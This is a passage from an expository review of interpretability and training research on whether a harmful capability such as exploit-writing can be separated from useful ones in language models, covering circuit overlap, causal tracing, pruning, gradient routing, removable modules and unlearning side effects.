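This is reassuring about the method, but it also shows that the index misses capabilities that can be separated in only one direction. The delayed task needs everything the simple comparison needs, plus memory. Deleting the memory might harm only the delayed task, but the index would still be close to zero, because any deletion that harms the simple comparison would also harm the delayed task. If a model must find flaws before it can exploit them, these two abilities would also score near zero, even if a developer could remove the ability to exploit flaws and keep the ability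 to find them.

The researchers also trained ten networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a display. Only a linear map could separate these abilities. Deleting the motion block cut motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, about chance, but colour accuracy only from 87% to 84%. Deleting the colour block cut colour accuracy much more than motion accuracy. Deleting the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so the two abilities also had something in common.

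In the same networks, a single direction predicted 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion, yet deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A network can represent information along a direction without depending on it. So if a feature, such as one for errors in handling memory, is active both when a model writes patches and when it writes exploits, researchers still need to delete it and test whether either ability gets worse.

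Saha and colleagues did not take this step with language models. They trained maps to separate grammar and meaning into two blocks, then used each block to search for similar sentences. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, the grammar block's advantage over the meaning block in finding sentences with the same structure was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means the other block found none. The meaning block's advantage in finding paraphrases was 0.66. When the researchers could only assign neurons to blocks, these figures were 0.33 and 0.16.

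This is good evidence that a linear map can separate information about grammar from information about meaning. Whether the abilities are separable is another matter, since nobody deleted the grammar block and checked whether the model wrote ungrammatical sentences that still made sense. (Some unlearning methods do delete subspaces from language models, so their side effects are a more direct test.)

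### How much circuits overlap

Two abilities might use the same features but combine them differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that analysing features describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from components interacting across layers. Some researchers therefore compare whole circuits.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks were formal and tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five were functional and tested things people do with language, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. Much evidence suggests that separate regions of the human brain handle these two kinds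 of ability.

To find a circuit, they paired each input with a similar one that calls for a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", and "The key on the cabinet" to "is". They then estimated how much the model's answer would change if a particular connection carried its value from the second sentence while the model was reading the first. They ranked all the connections by this effect and kept the smallest number from the top that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. To check a circuit, they ran the model with everything outside the circuit carrying values from the wrong sentence, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

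$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

In this formula, $m$ is the score of the intact model, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m_\varnothing$ is the score with nothing working normally. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone scores the same as the intact model.

They compared circuits in two main ways. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

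$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Cross-task faithfulness is the faithfulness of one task's circuit when the model performs the other task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Hanna and colleagues found no distinct network for the form of language when they measured overlap, because two formal tasks shared hardly more connections than a formal and a functional task did. Cross-task faithfulness did show some sign of a division. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks ended up together. This grouping was clearer when they built circuits from individual neurons or whole components instead of connections.

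Even so, a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. If low overlap were enough to make two abilities distinct, we would have to split grammatical competence into several unrelated abilities. The highest overlap in the study was only 0.43, between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

An overlap of 0.11 is still far more than chance, since two circuits that each contained a random 2% of a model's connections would overlap by about 0.01. Much of the excess came from what Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". The MLPs are the blocks in each layer that contain its neurons, and every circuit included all of them. Damaging a whole block could therefore harm all ten abilities, but this would show little about whether a finer intervention could separate them. When the researchers excluded the backbone, the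 circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts all connections equally. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 90 have an overlap of 0.82, but neither will perform the other's task if each lacks a connection that task requires. Conversely, two circuits with little overlap can perform each other's tasks if the few connections they share account for most of the performance on both.

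Overlap is also lower when circuits differ in size. Suppose one circuit has 100 connections, and another has 400 that include all of those 100. Their overlap is only 0.25, even though the larger circuit contains everything needed for the smaller circuit's task. Cross-task faithfulness would probably be high in one direction and low in the other, as we would expect if one ability were a prerequisite for the other. This makes it useful to report the two directions separately when making claims about harmful abilities.

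Hanna and colleagues argue that cross-task faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to connections with larger effects. They acknowledge that a circuit can score well partly because it leaves out components that work against the task, and that a threshold other than 85% might have given different results.

When a model stores features in overlapping directions, known as superposition, some connections between features arise as by-products. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) presents these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to describing the model's circuits in general. A connection in the weights between two features may therefore play no useful part in either capability.

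### Is there one correct list of features?

A researcher needs a way to count features before saying that two capabilities use the same one, but Elhage and colleagues found it difficult even to define a feature. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular. They did not want to count every function of the input as a feature, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. They also did not want to require that people understand a feature, since a model might learn something new.

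In practice, many researchers get their list from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $h$ of the model as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is that feature's strength in the current input. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ and penalises the total strength of the features, so that most strengths are zero for any given input. The method reverses the compression in the toy model, and many of the features it finds are much easier to interpret than neurons.

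But the researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary often divides a feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. With a small dictionary, the researcher might therefore find that a model uses the same "flaw in code" feature for patching and for exploiting, and with a larger one, that it uses a different feature for each. This is the problem of grain again, and both findings could be correct.

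A longer list of features doesn't necessarily give a developer more control. Suppose a feature splits into two whose directions have a cosine of 0.9. Deleting one also removes 81% of the other's squared length. The developer could leave the second untouched by deleting only the part of the first that is perpendicular to the second, but this removes just 19% of the first's squared length. For this kind of deletion, the two features in the dictionary are close to being one feature in the model.

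Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when a unique list of features exists for a network that learns to classify inputs generated by hidden variables. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best network represents the relevant variables linearly if it has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. A researcher can then recover the individual variables if only a few are active at once and no two such combinations look alike after compression. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and this kind of recovery fails.

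The three features in a plane illustrate the limit on how many can be active at once. We can always tell which feature is present when they appear one at a time, but if all three are present at equal strength, the activation is the same as if none were.

These results make it reasonable to look for features with sparse autoencoders, but they depend on there being a true list of variables behind the data. Nobody has such a list for the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so researchers can't check whether an autoencoder has recovered the right variables.

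### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Feature splitting might only reflect the chosen level of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem while holding the level of detail fixed. They trained networks on logical tasks such as "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation.

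In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits each computed the answer perfectly on their own, and the neurons in a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Researchers also searched the network for proposed algorithms and found perfect matches for two different ones, each in more than one place. The usual standards of interpretability research could not rule out any of these explanations.

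Large language models might be less ambiguous than networks with a handful of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested this in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The test questions required two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

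Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. It seemed more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

These alternatives weaken claims that two capabilities share neurons, as well as claims that they don't. Suppose a researcher can disrupt exploit-writing through either of two separate sets of neurons, and patching depends on only one of them. A researcher who finds the shared set will report that the two abilities use the same neurons, while a colleague who finds the other set will report that they use different ones. The second set is useful to developers because it offers a way to disrupt exploit-writing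 without affecting patching.

The answer can also depend on the kind of intervention. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons in a smaller model to zero, which reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%. But replacing their values with those from questions about other cities had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. The model depended on those values, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city. Two different abilities could therefore both fail when someone zeroes the same neurons, as the car's headlights and radio do without the battery.

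*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of analysis and reports that circuit explanations also change with these choices. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just the same mechanism under different names. The paper also cites work in which different input statistics produced structurally distinct circuits for the same computation, which is called "phantom specialisation". Requests for patches and requests for exploits usually differ in wording as well as in purpose. Before concluding that a model has separate circuits for them, a researcher should check whether those circuits differ more than the circuits for two differently worded sets of patching requests.

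Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One option is to require only that an explanation predict what a network will do or let people control it. This standard suits a developer who wants to remove a model's ability to write exploits but keep its ability to write patches. One dictionary may contain a feature that both abilities depend on, while another division of the same activations contains directions that affect only one of them. The first description can be accurate, but only the second helps the developer separate the abilities.

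## Can a harmful capability be found in, or confined to, one part of a model?

If a model's ability to write exploits were stored in one part, a developer could delete that part and leave the rest alone. Some researchers search an ordinary model for the part that stores a capability. Others change the training so that a new model stores it in a part they chose beforehand. Searching has proved less useful than it first seemed. Changing the training has worked well in small models, but so far only for separating topics. It has not been shown to separate writing exploits from writing patches, which belong to the same topic.

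### Causal tracing and fact editing

The best-known search was for facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers record its activations.
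2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", so that it will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one of the activations from the clean run.

If putting back one activation brings back the right answer, that activation was carrying the information. The size of the effect is

$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

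Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's state only in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there came from the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject.

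They tested this by editing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats a matrix of weights $W$ in one MLP as a lookup table. A vector $k$ stands for the subject, and $Wk$ is what the layer recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a vector $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes $W$ so that it returns $v$ for $k$. In the simplest case, where $k$ has length 1 and the vectors for other subjects point evenly in all directions, the new matrix is

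$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,k^{T}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives $v$, while multiplying it by any vector at right angles to $k$ gives the same result as before the edit. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and 96% of the time when the researchers reworded the question. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer a higher probability than the new one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edits. Edits to the middle layers carried over best to new wordings, which seemed to confirm the tracing.

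But a model can store even a single fact in more than one place. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Why tracing did not show where to edit

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned, and used ROME to overwrite each one at various layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects.

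The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME is usually applied in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate alone doesn't explain this. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there were few failures to predict, but they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

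Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit in one layer therefore does not show that the fact is stored there.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. For the same reason, a developer who traced exploit-writing to a few layers would not yet know whether those were the best layers to change. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual statements in fairly small models, and tracing may be a better guide for other abilities or with other methods. Until someone shows that it is, deleting the candidate weights and measuring what the model can still do, as Orgad and colleagues did, provides safer evidence.

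### Skills that networks learn only alongside simpler ones

A fact takes less to store than a skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied skills that build on one another. They trained small networks on strings of 0s and 1s. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to tell whether the number of 1s in four particular positions, out of 64, was odd or even. In a composite task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those positions combined. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which task to do.

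When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it. This is probably because the difficulty of learning such a task directly grows exponentially with the number of positions. A network that already has the four simple answers only has to combine them, which is as easy as learning one more simple task. In line with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one.

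In this case, a network may be unable to learn a narrow skill unless it also learns broader ones. Learning the broader skills does not necessarily give it the narrow one, and these networks learned the simple tasks first. If exploit-writing depends on general programming in the same way, nobody could efficiently train a model that only writes exploits, but a developer might still be able to train a model that programs well and does not write them. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks.

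### How pruning failed to isolate a skill

In a second experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and one composite. The families had no positions in common, so the skills were about as unrelated as skills can be. The researchers then tried to keep one composite skill and remove the other by deleting neurons. They scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the loss on the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first.

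As the researchers deleted neurons, performance on the wanted skill fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training could restore it. That was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. However, even when the researchers had deleted as many neurons as they could without destroying the wanted skill, they could often recover some of the unwanted one too.

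How entangled the skills were depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. In some networks, the same pruning permanently removed the unwanted skill. Since the tasks were identical in every network, the entanglement must have come from how each network happened to learn them. This is a good reason to report entanglement for a particular model rather than for two capabilities in general.

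They could also reduce it. They trained the networks further on the wanted skill, with a penalty added to the loss:

$$R = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ going into and out of one neuron. This penalty tends to push whole neurons to zero instead of shrinking every weight a little. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The extra training itself may explain part of this result, since a network trained on one skill for 10,000 steps may lose others anyway.

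Their experiment on a language model gave even weaker evidence that a skill is located in particular neurons. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, with the aim of keeping its ability to predict Python code. Deleting random components worked about as well as deleting those that seemed to matter least for Python, once the pruned model had received a moderate amount of further training.

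That looks inconsistent with the pruning experiment by Orgad and colleagues, where deleting chosen weights had a large effect and deleting random ones had almost none. But they deleted individual weights, a much finer intervention than deleting neurons, and measured the effect before any retraining. They also targeted a model's production of harmful answers, which alignment training may have concentrated in a few weights, while no comparable training had been applied to Python. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might have worked better, and that they did not check which other skills their pruned language models had lost.

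They end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks or whether its abilities come from one unified algorithm. If it is a collection, it should be possible to take some circuits and leave the rest. If its abilities come from one algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build.

### Gradient routing

Researchers can decide before training where a model will learn a skill, instead of searching for the skill afterwards. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the model compute its prediction as usual but block some of the gradients that would change the weights. They choose which gradients to block based on the example, so they control which part of the network learns from which data.

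They first tried this on images of handwritten digits. One network compressed each image to 32 numbers, and another reconstructed the image from them. Gradient routing, together with a penalty that kept the numbers small, encoded the digits 0 to 4 in the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 in the other 16. A separate network given only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur each time.

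By contrast, Cloud and colleagues found that when a network learned from only five of the digits in the ordinary way, its compressed images were good enough to reconstruct the other five too. How much the ten digits share therefore depends on the network, and can range from almost nothing to nearly everything.

Routing also affected what the model learned from related text that was not routed. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to one dimension of its activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption. Once one part of a network has begun to specialise in something, it also helps to predict related text. This reduces the errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less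 from it.

The researchers then took a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words connected with virology, such as "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the initial damage was at least as great on general text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its virology ability with two virology examples. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text. The method therefore did separate virology from general text, but only modestly and only after the repair.

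### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a small part of every layer for the topic they want to remove, such as one of 32 attention heads (components that move information between words) and 64 of 2,048 neurons. The training data fall into three groups:

| Training text | Weights that help to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
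|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other text | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The group without labels matters because nobody can label all the text used to train a large model. In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the harmful knowledge. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled and measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. When 20% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled, those stories came to 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore about 0.7%,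 and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They also looked at how strongly each story would change each set of weights if nothing blocked the gradients. Spanish stories would mostly change the reserved weights and English stories would mostly change the others, as absorption predicts.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles and a more strictly filtered model that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on general topics, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. However, it learned more slowly, as if about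 5% of the training computation had been wasted.

The removal held up fairly well under retraining. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, as did the model trained with strict filtering. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it removed by a standard unlearning method needed only 50. The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the amount in the original training data, so the SGTM model was relearning the subject more than recovering knowledge it still had.

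### Removable modules for several topics

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, one from before a topic is deleted and one from after. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this to several topics that a developer can switch on or off independently. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic.

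In GRAM, every layer has a large core MLP and one small extra MLP, called an auxiliary module, for each restricted topic. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, it uses the core and the virology module to predict the text. This training always updates the virology module but sometimes leaves the general weights, including the core, frozen. When the model trains on general text, a random module is occasionally on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

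Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model reads dual-use text. In the main experiments they were only partly frozen, because full freezing also hurts performance on topics the model is supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues showed this on a set of children's stories by varying how often the general weights could learn from restricted topics. When the weights never learned from these topics, the model performed worst on everything. Letting them learn every time raised the score on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the score on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The developer therefore has to choose how much general performance to give up for more thorough removal.

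These scores are compute ratios. Let $L(s)$ be the loss that an ordinary model, trained on everything, has reached after $s$ steps of training. We can run this curve backwards to find the step at which the ordinary model reached any given loss. The compute ratio of another model $M$ is

$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of } M)}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and reached $M$'s loss after 5,000, then $M$ has a compute ratio of 0.5. This measure makes topics of different difficulty comparable, but a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that $M$ has lost half its ability, because loss falls fast at first and then very slowly. If loss after $s$ steps were proportional to $s^{-0.1}$, for example, $M$'s loss would be only 7% higher than the ordinary model's.

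### How closely GRAM matched filtered models

A developer who wanted several versions of a model could train each from scratch on data without the relevant topics, and Roland and colleagues used models trained this way as their standard. The first comparison used 26-million-parameter models and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. "After retraining" means after a short attempt to restore the removed topics.

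| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Each adapter is a small set of extra weights for one restricted topic, added to a model trained only on general stories. Unlearning seemed to work reasonably well until retraining restored almost everything it had appeared to remove.

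One GRAM model did nearly as well as five filtered models. But the filtered models still scored 0.78 on average on the topics removed from their training data, even though they had never read a story on those topics. Most of what helps a model predict such a story is ordinary English. At best, GRAM approximates a model that never read the restricted text, which leaves open how much such a model can still do.

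In the main test, models with 800 million parameters were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, including web pages, code and scientific papers. They were also trained on about 40 million tokens from each of four restricted topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. The general text included papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that differences in performance would reflect the subject and not the format.

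GRAM again came close to the five filtered models on general text, the topics it kept and the topics it removed, using a fifth of their total training computation. Turning a module off raised the loss mainly on specialist words, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence on nuclear physics. The virology score was as good with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, so one model could be set up in 16 ways. The adapters matched GRAM when only one was on, but generally did worse when combined.

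Roland and colleagues then repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three topics. GRAM's results tracked those of the filtered models at every size, apart from an unusually high virology score at 5 billion, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure. Compute ratios on the removed topics fell as models grew, meaning that larger models fell further behind ordinary models of their own size. But the researchers note that the larger models were still better at the removed topics in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

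Resistance to retraining also increased with model size, but part of the increase came from the test's design. The attempt to restore a topic always used about half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. Each method also had only one run at the two largest sizes.

GRAM showed its clearest advantage when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, using models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the general weights learned the restricted topics from it. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text and updated all the weights. After the researchers switched the modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics, while the other two methods both scored 0.85. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption would explain this result, but the researchers have not tested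 this directly.

### Separating topics and separating uses

GRAM shows that a model can be useful when its virology is confined to a part that someone can delete, but it doesn't show that ordinary models are already arranged this way. The digits and the effect of the random seed in Michaud and colleagues' networks both suggest that the arrangement depends on how a model learned. So even if a company is right that it can't separate two abilities in its current model, it might have been able to train a comparable model in which they were separate.

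How far this applies to exploits is uncertain, because the experiments measured how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues point out that loss, the measure of prediction error, is generally a good predictor of performance on practical tasks. But their cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. A model that predicts these papers badly may still write working exploits if exploits depend mainly on programming and reasoning, which it would learn from the general text. Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos Preview's skill at exploits to general progress of this kind. Models with 800 million parameters are also too small for a serious test of exploit-writing, which would require repeating the experiment on a much larger model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model, and nobody has tested whether the separation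 survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Deciding how to divide the data is a harder problem. Roland and colleagues divided their text by topic, so switching off the cybersecurity module makes the model worse at predicting all security papers, whether they would help a defender or an attacker. That suits a company that wants to give vetted security firms full access to the model's cybersecurity capabilities and other customers none. To offer patches to everyone but withhold exploits, the company would need to divide security text by use, which is difficult because a single report on a flaw often helps with both.

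Absorption, which helps when unlabelled text belongs to the restricted topic, might then become a disadvantage. The dimension reserved for "California" also absorbed "Oregon", and a module for exploits might similarly absorb what the model learns about patches. Deleting the module would then damage both abilities. More precise labels might prevent this, but no one has yet tried to route two uses of the same knowledge to different parts of a model.

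Roland and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, warn that when a harmful capability overlaps substantially with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible "regardless of method". Cloud and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to gradient routing, which they developed, and claim only that it could plausibly reduce the side effects of removing an entangled capability.

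## What do the side effects of unlearning show?

Most existing models have no removable modules like GRAM's, so a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a subject has to change the model after training. Unlearning methods try to do this, and they often remove some harmless abilities too. This loss may mean that the harmful and harmless abilities are entangled, but it can also come from a crude method or a badly chosen target. A lack of side effects doesn't show that the abilities are separate, because the method may have removed very little.

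### The forget set and the retain set

An unlearning method needs two collections of text. The forget set contains material the model should lose, and the retain set contains material it should keep. The method trains the model further so that it gets worse on the forget set and stays the same on the retain set.

Much of this research uses a test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. The design relies partly on the idea that a model lacking the prerequisites for a dangerous task should also be unable to do the task. But harmless work may need the same background knowledge. Li and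 colleagues warn that unlearning it may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity, and suggest giving approved users the original model.

They also proposed an unlearning method, first called CUT and now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU acts on the activations in the middle of the model and not on its answers. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h'(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert^2.$$

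Here $x_f$ is text from the forget set and $x_r$ is text from the retain set. $h$ is the original model's activations, and $h'$ is the activations of the model in training. The vector $u$ points in a random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set matters. The first term is lowest when all forget text produces the same meaningless activations, and the second is lowest when activations on retain text have not changed.

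This loss treats the dangerous and harmless parts of a forget passage alike. A passage on a dangerous virus also contains ordinary virology, and the first term rewards the model for losing both. Only the retain set can protect the ordinary virology. If that set is general text with little virology in it, the loss does almost nothing to preserve the subject.

### How a general test can hide the damage

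The usual check for side effects is MMLU, a general test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. According to a summary of the Center for AI Safety's 2024 paper *The WMDP Benchmark*, the unlearning method lowered WMDP scores to chance and left MMLU scores almost unchanged.

More recent methods give similar results. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 43.10% to 26.47%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. With RMU, the scores were 28.20% and 57.50%.

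These MMLU scores provide almost no information about harmless security knowledge. If a model's accuracy in one average-sized subject fell from 60% to 30%, its MMLU score would drop by only about half a point. The 0.85-point drop could come from a slight loss in every subject, or from the model being reduced to guessing in one subject and losing some accuracy in another.

Turani and colleagues' method could plausibly cause a concentrated loss. It compares each question with the forget set and, if their topics are similar enough, turns the model's activations away from those typical of forget text. A defender's question about security may well be similar enough to trigger this.

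In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) looked for damage closer to the target. They treated MMLU's 166 virology questions as harmless questions closely related to WMDP's biology questions. They removed the answer options so that the model had to write its own answers, which another AI model graded. The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. NPO is an unlearning method that trains a model to treat the forget set's answers as bad.

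| | WMDP biology, correct | Virology, correct | Virology, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 34.3% | 0% |
| After RMU | 8.4% | 24.7% | 0% |
| After NPO | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0% |
| After refusal training | 2.0% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

RMU removed about 80% of the correct answers on WMDP and 28% of those on virology. On multiple-choice questions from virology, general biology and subjects outside science, the model's average score fell much less, from 79.7% to 72.7%. The virology drop amounts to only about 16 questions in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain.

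Refusal training seems to have lowered virology performance even more than RMU did, but probably not by removing knowledge. The model refused nearly half of the questions and got 42% of the rest right, a higher rate than the original model's. Tests of side effects should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers to avoid confusing propensity with capability.

### Measuring damage by distance

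Virology is only one neighbouring subject, at one distance from the unlearned material. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, compared the effects of unlearning at three distances. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. After unlearning each forget set separately, they tested the model on that set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

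Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between. A ratio of 2 means this number doubled after unlearning. They also used multiple-choice questions about the passages to test one combination of model and method, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and gradient ascent. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget set badly and does nothing to protect other text.

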